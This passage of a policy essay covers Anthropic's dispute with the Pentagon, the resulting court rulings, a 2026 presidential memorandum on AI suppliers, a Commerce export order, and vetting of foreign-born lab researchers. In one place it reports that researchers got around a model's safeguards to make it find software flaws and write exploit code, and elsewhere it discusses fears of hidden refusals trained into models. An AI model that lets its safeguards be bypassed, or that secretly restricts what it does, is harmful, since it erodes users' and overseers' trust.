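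Parts of this argument have held up. OpenAI's employees objected to the liability shield before the company abandoned it, and the November report suggests that staff saw the danger in unreleased models well before the public could. The claim about stock prices is weaker, because many of these employees own valuable shares and both companies were preparing to sell stock to the public. A representative elected by the staff might also try to protect the value of their shares.

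Officials in Washington told Curi that the companies opposed proposals at some points and supported them at others. A source close to the administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, which no longer led on policy, and had complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. On this view, unelected researchers can undo what an elected government negotiates with a company's leaders.

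The complaint deserves some weight, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from unnamed sources, and a White House official contradicted it by calling OpenAI an incredible partner. The official pointed to the voluntary safety accord that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies had signed with President Trump in late September. The executives were able to commit their companies to the accord, whatever their researchers thought. Critics who prefer light regulation also have a reason to dislike researchers who want more regulation.

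Like the researchers, the executives are unelected. Brockman used his money to try to influence who sat in Congress, and the employees who opposed this were trying to reduce a private influence on public policy as well as exert their own. How people use such influence matters more than whether they have it. Signing a petition or giving to a candidate is ordinary politics and leaves the decision to the government. Threatening to withhold rare skills unless a company rejects a lawful policy is harder to defend on democratic grounds, although researchers have as much right to resign as anyone else.

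Officials can guard against changes of mind inside a company by relying less on its goodwill. A law or a signed contract binds a lab even after its researchers revolt or its chief executive has second thoughts. Trump called the accord only "morally binding", so it does not offer that protection. Congress could also give lab employees a protected way to report dangerous unreleased models to a designated agency, with rules for handling trade secrets. Researchers would then have an alternative to posting on X, and officials would not have to depend on what a chief executive chose to tell them.

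## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A contract binds a lab only to terms that its leaders have accepted. The clearest case so far of a frontier lab's leaders refusing the government came in February 2026, when Dario Amodei and his colleagues at Anthropic rejected terms that the Pentagon wanted in its AI contracts. The Pentagon then blacklisted the company.

### From a contract clause to a blacklist

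The US military began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic was the first company to supply an advanced model for classified government work, according to *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of BBC reporting. Analysts used Claude to sort satellite images and drone footage and help identify possible targets. Much of this work ran through the Maven Smart System, an intelligence platform from the contractor Palantir.

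Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on February 26, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the later appeals court opinion by the AI news site Bot Mutiny.

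The Pentagon already distrusted the company. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

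President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products about an hour before the deadline on February 27, as Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports. Hegseth then announced on X that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. His formal decision on March 3 was narrower. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security, and covered the use of Claude in the Pentagon's own systems. Three days later the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

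### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and on March 9 Anthropic challenged both designations in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defense procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | An adversary | Any person |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
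| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Judge set the designation aside on August 27, 2026 | Judges upheld the designation 2-1 on September 25, 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin had provisionally blocked the first designation in March, calling it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". She partly relied on department records that listed Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the designation. In August she ruled that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

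The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation while the case continued. The judges thought financial harm to one company mattered less than letting the military choose its AI suppliers during the war with Iran.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They read the 2018 law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product so as to deny its function, even with noble intentions. In their view, Anthropic fell within the law because it shapes what Claude will and won't do.

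Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She noted that "manipulate" appears in the law next to "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that the word means something deliberately subversive and deceptive. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

Henderson's reading seems more natural for a law about tampering. The majority's reading could cover almost any AI company, because every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests. The majority defends its reading better on the wording than on these consequences, since Congress did write "any person" into the 2018 law.

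The judges also disagreed with Lin about the motive. Katsas and Rao accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term. They said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in the other law. The difference in definitions explains how one designation could fall and the other survive, but it does not fully reconcile the two accounts of why Hegseth acted.

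Much of the argument concerned what Anthropic could do to a model after delivering it. According to the law firm Jones Walker, Lin had found that the company could not access, change or shut down a model running inside the government's secure networks, and that the government had not rebutted this. Anthropic told the appeals court that the Pentagon had since abandoned its claim of an "operational veto". According to Law & Crime's report on the company's reply brief, the Pentagon was now concerned that Anthropic might secretly build limits into a future model before delivery and that testing might miss them.

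The majority accepted a form of the new argument: Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." This argument is about frontier AI expertise, because a buyer can own a perfectly reliable copy of today's model and still depend on the people who make the next one.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials filed in support. The court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), thinks it will probably agree to rehear the case, because in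 three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive. But three cases are not many, and full courts rarely grant rehearings. The designation stays in force in the meantime.

### Who should decide what the military may do

The Pentagon argues that the military's use of AI should be under democratic control. Voters elect a president and Congress, Congress passes laws on war and surveillance, and courts enforce them. If a supplier adds its own rules, a few unelected executives decide which lawful missions the military can carry out. A missile manufacturer has no such say over targets. Commanders would also find it hard to keep track of each AI company's different exceptions during an operation.

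Software makes this worse because a company can train its rules into the product, where the buyer may not see them. According to Lawfare, the government argued in the California case that undisclosed guardrails reflecting Anthropic's private morality could endanger soldiers and civilians. Katsas called the prospect of overly constrained models shutting down during important operations "deeply sobering" (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

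Anthropic's leaders said that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, so such weapons could kill American troops as well as civilians. They know better than most officials how their models fail. They also had reason to doubt that requiring use to be "lawful" was enough protection against mass surveillance. The executive branch usually interprets the law first, sometimes in secret, and much surveillance law predates software that can search and combine millions of people's records.

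A company that thinks a use is dangerous may also decline to sell. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals judges that the Pentagon could have bought a different model instead of damaging the company's reputation (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

These positions are more compatible than the lawsuits suggest. The military's right to choose its missions does not oblige any particular company to help. Dunbar's answer is incomplete, though. Contractors had built Claude into military systems and could have kept using it after the Pentagon stopped buying it directly, so the department needed a way to prevent that.

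The Pentagon could have issued a blanket procurement rule requiring contractors to use only models licensed for all lawful purposes in its systems, and that might have been enough. The majority defended Hegseth's "clean break" by arguing that examining every contractor's use of Claude would cause delay, expense and uncertainty. The procurement rule would also have avoided most of that work, without describing an American company as a security threat.

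Officials often cannot tell whether a lab's warning is sincere, but Anthropic's losses suggest that this one was. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. It may have gained some goodwill from staff and customers, but it could have advertised its principles for much less money. A sincere warning can still be wrong, and the accounts of the dispute do not identify any operation that the two limits stopped.

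Politics may explain part of the escalation. Well before January, Trump officials had criticized Anthropic for hiring people from the Biden administration and for supporting regulation. Hegseth might have treated a friendlier company more gently, and what OpenAI obtained from him is some evidence of that.

### Employees and rival labs

In late February, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their own leaders to refuse the same two uses. Employees of both companies, acting in their personal capacities, then filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit on March 13 and another in April, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

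On the night of February 27, hours after Trump's ban, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement to put the company's models on the Pentagon's classified networks. He said that it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, and he asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms. But OpenAI had accepted the wording that Anthropic rejected, "all lawful purposes", so the agreement's protections depended largely on existing law and policy.

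Elon Musk's xAI also supplied models, and Google's Gemini was already on GenAI.mil, the military's unclassified AI platform. The industry was more willing to defend Anthropic in court than to turn down military work. TechNet (2026) and three other technology trade associations filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

The Pentagon found replacements despite the employees' support. Signing a letter or a brief is much weaker than threatening to quit, which OpenAI's staff did in 2023. A walkout at several companies over a competitor's contract would also have been hard to organize.

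The role of Anthropic's employees is less clear. They may have made a deal harder to reach, as Curi's source complained, but Amodei defended the limits publicly and probably did not need much persuading. The people who refused had formal authority over the company, and their refusal mattered because Claude was already inside military systems.

### How long it took to replace Claude

The removal of Claude is unusually direct evidence of how much a government depended on one lab. In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran to other models, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The Pentagon also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while it looked for alternatives. This seems inconsistent with calling the product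 a serious risk, but it makes sense if the military could not yet do without it.

The 180 days ran out on September 2. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic and that the Maven work had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC's sources said the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran. A former defense official told the BBC that such systems are not "plug and play" and that removing them is painful.

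The process took about seven months, which is a long time during a war but short for replacing an important military system. The Pentagon managed it because other labs had comparable models and wanted the business. The result might have been very different if Anthropic had been several years ahead of the other labs.

Nobody outside the government can say how much quality the military lost by replacing Claude. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster, but he had been one of the main advocates of the switch. An unnamed official told Vincent that Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to features that GenAI.mil lacked, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison is weak evidence about the replacement models themselves.

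### Trump's rules for AI suppliers

On June 5, while the lawsuits continued, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), in which he blamed previous administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". Michael was franker in September, calling the Pentagon's reliance on one model a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. If the Pentagon had relied on another company, that company's model could have fallen behind the frontier and left the military with an inferior tool.

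The memorandum directs the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to use a variety of suppliers. It gave them 120 days, until October 3, to change their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt the newest models from multiple vendors. It also covers a reserve of outside AI experts and help for companies in vetting personnel.

A second rule requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of a deployed AI system, disable it or degrade it. Companies also may not materially modify the system without the government's knowledge and approval.

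Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to these policies. The rule also applies to subcontractors. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to one year when national security requires it, such as for urgent operations or testing, and must report each waiver to two senior White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not specify how many refusals make a pattern, or whether an agency can renew a waiver.

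The rule on control is fairly easy to apply to a model already delivered. An agency can run the weights on its own computers and test each update before accepting it. But Lin found that Claude already worked much like this inside the secure networks, and Anthropic said that it had no remote "kill switch". The rule would have done little to settle the dispute, which was about permitted uses and future versions.

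The rule also leaves unclear whether training a model to refuse certain requests counts as an ability to "prevent use". If it does, every frontier lab breaks the rule. Agencies could deal with this by requiring companies to disclose the refusals they train into a model, testing for undisclosed ones, and stating in the contract which ones they accept. That would address the Pentagon's legitimate fear of hidden limits and let a company be open about the limits it wants.

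### Several suppliers, the same few labs

Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, assessed the memorandum separately for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen describes the government as a large customer for a technology that it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". He sees the use of several rival suppliers as a way to keep any one of them from becoming a choke point.

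Using several suppliers protects an agency well against trouble at a single company. If one chief executive refuses a contract or one lab falls behind, an agency with three other suppliers already in place might switch in weeks instead of seven months. Each supplier would also have less bargaining power, because its refusal would do less damage.

Having several suppliers protects an agency much less if they all refuse for the same reason. Suppose an agency has four suppliers, and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing an important request in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all four refuse is 1 in 10,000. If there is also a 2 percent chance of an event that turns staff at every lab against the military, such as a massacre by an autonomous weapon, the risk of losing all four rises to about 2 percent, roughly 200 times as high. These numbers are invented,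 but the labs do share this kind of risk. They draw on the same small group of experienced people, and employees at two of Anthropic's competitors publicly took its side.

Having several contracts also does not give the government the skill to maintain a model. Officials who hold a model's weights can run it indefinitely, but they need people with frontier experience to correct a strange failure or retrain it for a new task. Most of those people work for the suppliers. The memorandum lets agencies adapt open models or develop their own, which would protect them from a supplier's refusal, but those models would probably be weaker.

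The rules can also conflict. Every company the government expels leaves it with fewer suppliers, and only a handful of American labs are near the frontier. The military's multi-supplier system already excludes Anthropic, whose model led the Artificial Analysis index in November. Horowitz asks how the United States benefits from losing the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies. Part of the Pentagon's answer is that a model is less useful to the military if it can't use it freely, however well the model scores. But that is a weak reason to give up the uses Anthropic was willing to allow, such as sorting satellite images.

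It would be better for agencies to keep a reluctant lab as a supplier for the work it accepts, and to make sure that at least two others can take over anything urgent. Agencies would need to practice switching before a crisis, because a replacement under contract might not work inside a system like Maven. They should also check whether their models all depend on one contractor's software, since the military would still depend on Palantir if it could reach four AI suppliers only through Palantir.

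Nguyen argues that Congress, not the executive alone, should set the limits on military and intelligence uses of AI. A law against the kinds of surveillance Anthropic feared would apply to every supplier and outlast any contract. It would also give labs less reason to write their own restrictions. Amodei might still have refused to supply autonomous weapons, and Congress could not easily make his researchers build them. But the government would then be asking other companies to follow rules that elected legislators had debated in public.

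## The June 2026 export order and foreign-born researchers

On June 12, 2026, a week after President Trump signed his memorandum on AI suppliers, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models without a license. The ban covered foreigners on Anthropic's own staff, including any who had helped build the models, and lasted 18 days. The government had struggled to do without the lab's models during the Pentagon dispute, but in June it needed only a single letter to cut off part of the lab's workforce from its newest models.

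### The deemed-export rule

American export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. If an engineer in California shows a controlled design to a colleague who is an Indian citizen, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rule applies when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a "foreign person". The release counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

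US citizens and green card holders (permanent residents) do not count as foreign persons, wherever they were born. A researcher from Beijing with a green card can therefore see material that a colleague from Toronto on a work visa cannot. The rule mostly affects people who arrived recently. It affects Chinese and Indian citizens for longer than most, because they often wait years for green cards under the law's annual limit on how many can go to people from one country.

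Defense contractors, chipmakers and universities have worked under the rule for decades, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. It had mattered less to frontier labs. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the June order as the first time the Commerce Department had treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have covered model weights, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it.

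### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, using the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was public and blocked most hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went only to selected organizations that used it to defend computer systems.

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license for exports of two Anthropic models, including deemed exports, "to any destination worldwide" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties"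 for violations. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Officials had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards, prompting it to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the flaws minor and the order a misunderstanding. It later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. According to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), Trump adviser David Sacks said the administration had told Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Both accounts could be true, since a company may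 well refuse to withdraw a product over a flaw it considers trivial.

On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5 (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). For the next four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could legally use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not the version built for the public. On June 30 he lifted the remaining controls, including those on deemed exports (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, and staff and compute for joint testing.

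The order's legal basis was doubtful. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, and Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for applying it to every foreign person in the world. It is also unclear whether letting someone use a model "releases" any technology. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that the weights stay on American servers and only access to the model's abilities crosses the border. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had told companies for years that remote use of software is not an export.

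Giving a foreign employee direct access to the weights, however, is probably a release, according to the Harvard article. The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for a small group of Anthropic's staff and weakest for the company's customers. One customer sued on June 23, a week before the government withdrew the controls.

### The effect on research staff

Nobody has published a measure of the harm to Anthropic's research. Foreign employees lost Mythos 5 for two weeks and Fable 5 for 18 days, though they could still use older models such as Claude Opus 4.8. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* reports that many Anthropic employees are foreign nationals, but gives no number. According to NDTV's *US order on AI models leaves Anthropic workers confused*, citing the New York Times, managers changed their explanations several times, and one employee wrote,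 "Does anyone know what to believe?" None of these accounts mentions a resignation, but 18 days is too short for many people to change jobs or countries.

The order's wording may have affected staff unintentionally. Lutnick said he was worried about foreign military intelligence, standard export language covers foreign persons wherever they are, and he exempted Anthropic's employees the first time he revised the order. But Just Security cites a report in The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models. They left the idea out of a June executive order after companies objected.

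According to The State of AI, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere.

The government still has these powers. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. He added that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they ignore the administration's voluntary review process, S&P Global (2026) reports. A chief executive whose best researchers are on visas has more to lose from such a letter than one whose researchers are citizens, so officials have extra leverage over the leaders of labs that depend on foreign staff.

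### How much of the expertise is foreign

The usual estimate is that about 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It comes from *Voices of Innovation*, published in July 2023 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. CSET listed the 100 researchers at American institutions with the most AI papers from 2010 to 2021, the 100 with the most citations, and the 100 with the highest h-index, which combines the two. Because the lists overlapped, they contained 217 people in total. Fifty were from China, 14 from India, 10 from Britain and 9 from Taiwan.

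Most of these researchers were not frontier lab staff. About three-quarters had worked mainly at universities, and most were late in their careers or retired. CSET would count an American with an Oxford degree as foreign-educated, which raises the figure, but it left people with unclear backgrounds out of the foreign group, which lowers it. It did not determine anyone's immigration status. Many of the 217 have probably become citizens or permanent residents, so an order like Lutnick's would affect far fewer than 70 percent of them.

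Other data suggest a similar share. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, report that only 31 percent of the researchers at American institutions in their 2019 conference sample had a first degree from the United States. The 11 researchers Mark Zuckerberg named for Meta's superintelligence lab in 2025 are a newer and much smaller group, but closer to the frontier. All were immigrants, and seven were born in China (The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025)).

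In Carnegie China's 2025 count, most China-educated AI researchers worked in China, so Just Security's statement that 72 percent of them now work at American institutions is wrong or out of date.

Semafor warned that if the government applied the June order to every lab, developing frontier models might become illegal, because so many foreigners work on them. That goes too far, since labs could apply for licenses or reorganize their teams, but losing even a few people could hurt a lab. No lab publishes the actual figures, but as a hypothetical example, suppose 15 people make the main decisions about a lab's training runs. If ten of them are foreign-born and three of those ten are still on temporary visas, a nationality ban would immediately remove a fifth of the group.

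### Three policies

A government worried about foreign staff could ban them from frontier models, let labs hire whomever they trust, or require stricter checks for employees whose access could cause more damage.

A ban is quick to order and fairly easy to audit. Leaving labs alone keeps recruits coming and costs nothing at first, but the labs may miss warning signs. Lyons (2026) writes in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* that a company hiring a researcher has no sure way to learn whether a program linked to China's military is paying them a second salary. Lyons, a former CIA officer, co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies counter economic espionage. No law requires people to disclose such payments. Scaled checks would find some of them, but they take time and depend on judgment.

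### A control plan for a frontier lab

Companies in other industries manage this problem with a technology control plan, a written procedure for who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. BIS expects such a plan to cover management commitment, physical and information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Just Security argues that every frontier lab whose foreign staff might see controlled information should have one. A lab could do it in six steps:

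1. List what needs protection, such as weights, training code, unreleased models and the results of dangerous-capability tests.
2. Sort jobs by the worst damage a person in each could do.
3. Check the people in each group to a matching depth.
4. Apply for a license when a foreign person's job requires controlled technology. Each application covers one person, who has to stay off the controlled work until it is approved.
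5. Log what staff ask internal models and what the models answer. Logging which files people open is not enough, because a model can generate controlled information that nobody has stored.
6. Train the staff, audit the plan and report violations.

The plan would hardly affect a Canadian engineer who maintains the lab's billing system. She uses released models and never works with the weights. The lab checks her immigration status and makes sure she is not on the government's lists of restricted people, but she doesn't need a license.

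A harder case is an evaluator who tests whether an unreleased model could help someone build a biological weapon. The model's answers may be controlled information, so showing them to him could be a deemed export even if the model itself is not export-controlled. The State Department's arms-export rules are a possible basis for asking whether he travels regularly to a country of concern, keeps in contact with its agents or citizens, or has money or business there.

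The researcher's nationality still affects whether he needs a license. An exception for partner countries may cover him if he is British, but there is no comparable exception for Chinese nationals, who would need a license for any controlled civilian technology. For military data, the policy under the arms-export rules is to refuse licenses for Chinese nationals. The lab would probably have to keep a Chinese researcher off the weapons tests, but he could still study something else, such as whether the model deceives its users.

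A Chinese evaluator who phones his parents every week is in continuing contact with Chinese citizens. If the lab counts that as failing the question about contacts, almost nobody from China will pass, and the plan will become a nationality ban. The checker has to find out who the contacts are and whether any of them has an interest in the evaluator's work.

The few people who can copy the raw weights need the strictest checks. Just Security suggests adapting the government's criteria for security clearances, which include foreign influence and financial trouble, and repeating the checks throughout employment. Citizens should go through them too, because an American with large gambling debts may be a bigger risk than a Korean with none. The lab could also require two people to approve every copy, so that a mistake in vetting one of them matters less.

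Just Security's version of the plan puts everyone who queries unreleased models in the middle group. That could be most of the technical staff at a frontier lab, so the plan could cost much more than the article implies. A lab could shrink the group by giving most employees an internal version of the models with safeguards switched on.

A plan based on access also protects weights better than ideas. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director who now leads CSET, explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that researchers often carry unpublished methods in their heads to new companies and countries. A pre-training researcher may know the lab's best methods without being able to copy the weights or run a weapons test. Labs should therefore sort jobs by what people know as well as by what they can access. The few hundred people with frontier training experience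 belong in the top group.

Such a plan would not have prevented the June shutdown, because Anthropic still would not have known which of its customers were foreign. But it would have let the company show officials which employees could access the weights, and Lutnick might have exempted the rest from the start.

### Who does the checking

Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that hires an outside investigator for a background check must describe the inquiry to the job candidate in writing, get written consent, and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Lyons told senators that these requirements can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. He has a point, since a spy could learn from the report what the company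 noticed. But an innocent candidate who can't read it can't correct mistakes, such as the investigator confusing her with someone of the same name.

The White House memorandum, NSPM-11, offers a way around part of this problem. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies until October 3 to develop security partnerships with willing companies. These partnerships may include help with vetting. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation. Congress could also override the California procedures for a short list of sensitive jobs.

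The memorandum does not specify which jobs the offer of help covers, what standard a person has to meet or how to challenge a mistake. The offer is also awkward for Anthropic, because one of the departments that would provide the help officially considers the company a supply-chain risk. Federal employees and contractors can usually contest the loss of a security clearance. Lab staff who fail a check based on secret advice should have a similar right, even if only an independent reviewer can see all the evidence.

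Vetting may also be less urgent than other security work. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. Personnel vetting was on the agenda but not among the ten areas they rated most important, which included sharing threat information and building tamper-proof hardware for model weights.

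### The case for tighter limits

Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. Lyons said that China's recruitment programs offer signing bonuses of half a million dollars or more, along with housing, laboratory space and shares in companies. He also said that Chinese citizens can go to prison under a 2017 intelligence law for refusing to cooperate with their government. By his count, American prosecutors bring only ten to twenty economic espionage cases a year. One such case led to the January 2026 conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer.

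Coercion does not depend on character, which is the hardest part of this argument to answer. A loyal, solvent and honest researcher may pass every background check and then hear that officials have visited his parents. No check can detect pressure that has not started yet. If the most valuable ideas fit in a sentence, he could reveal one by giving in just once.

But the June order is poorly matched to this danger. It covered Canadians and Koreans, whom Chinese law does not bind, and left out naturalized Americans with parents in China. A ban limited to Chinese citizens would make more sense, though it would still miss the naturalized group and would restrict the field's largest source of foreign talent.

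Lyons's own remedies include checking federal contractors for foreign influence, according to IPWatchdog's *Broader Concerns Over AI Emerge in Senate Judiciary Hearing on Chinese IP* (2026). He also proposed money or immigration benefits for people inside China's recruitment programs who report what they know. Many of those people are Chinese researchers, who are unlikely to confide in a government that is trying to get rid of them.

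### Would exclusion help China?

Critics said the order would drive experts to rivals. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that it would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI to return to China (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

The record since 2019 only partly supports this. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long visa delays in that period and prosecutions of Chinese researchers that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Yet only ten of the 100 Chinese researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's study had returned to China by 2025, which suggests that suspicion alone drives few established researchers out.

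A ban would be a stronger push, however, because it would take away researchers' work. Even a few departures can matter. Two of the ten who went back to China founded companies, two took senior roles at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, who has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon, started Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the best in China.

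The classic example is the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen. He came from China in 1935, studied at MIT and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which developed rockets for the US Army. He worked on secret projects during the Second World War although he was a Chinese citizen, and in 1945 he went to Germany with an American military mission to question its rocket engineers. He applied for American citizenship in 1949.

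In June 1950 the FBI questioned Qian Xuesen about whether he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. He denied it, but the military revoked his clearance. When he tried to leave for China that summer, officials seized his papers and held him for about two weeks. The government then ordered his deportation but would not let him go, partly so that his knowledge would become outdated. He spent five years largely confined to the Los Angeles area. The United States released him in 1955, during talks with China about Americans held there. A year later he was running China's new missile academy. China launched its first home-built ballistic missile in 1960, and in 1966 it tested one with a nuclear warhead.

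This supports the critics up to a point. Qian wanted to become an American, lost his work, and went on to build missiles for a rival. He might have gone anyway, since he had an aging father in China, but his application for citizenship suggests he meant to stay.

China's gain is less certain. Its first missile was a copy of a Soviet one, and Soviet engineers helped with the program until 1960. By 1955, Qian had done no secret work for five years. He was valuable mostly because he knew how to organize a missile program and train people for it, and because China's leaders gave him the authority to do so. Without him, China would probably still have built missiles, perhaps some years later. People also remember Qian because he succeeded, and have forgotten other scientists who went home and changed little.

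A single returning expert would probably matter less now than in 1955, when China had very few rocket engineers, because it now has thousands of capable AI researchers. The exception might be someone who has led training runs larger than any Chinese labs have had the chips to attempt.

Qian's case is also a poor argument for either abandoning vetting or relying on it blindly. He had worked on secret projects for years as a Chinese citizen, and he lost his clearance because of disputed evidence about his friends in the 1930s, not because of a nationality rule. Vetting done that way can drive out an expert just as a ban can. A fair check would look mainly at a person's present conduct and let them respond to the evidence against them.

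A researcher who fails a check for access to model weights may still be suitable for most other jobs at a lab, and the lab should offer them one. Caltech kept Qian on as a professor, but he had little reason to stay with federal agents watching him.

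## Theft of AI know-how and China's own supply of researchers

A country that cannot attract an expert like Qian Xuesen can steal what such people have written down, or train its own experts. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, tried to build a Chinese company using stolen documents. The Chinese lab DeepSeek built its models mostly with people who had never studied or worked abroad.

### What Ding took

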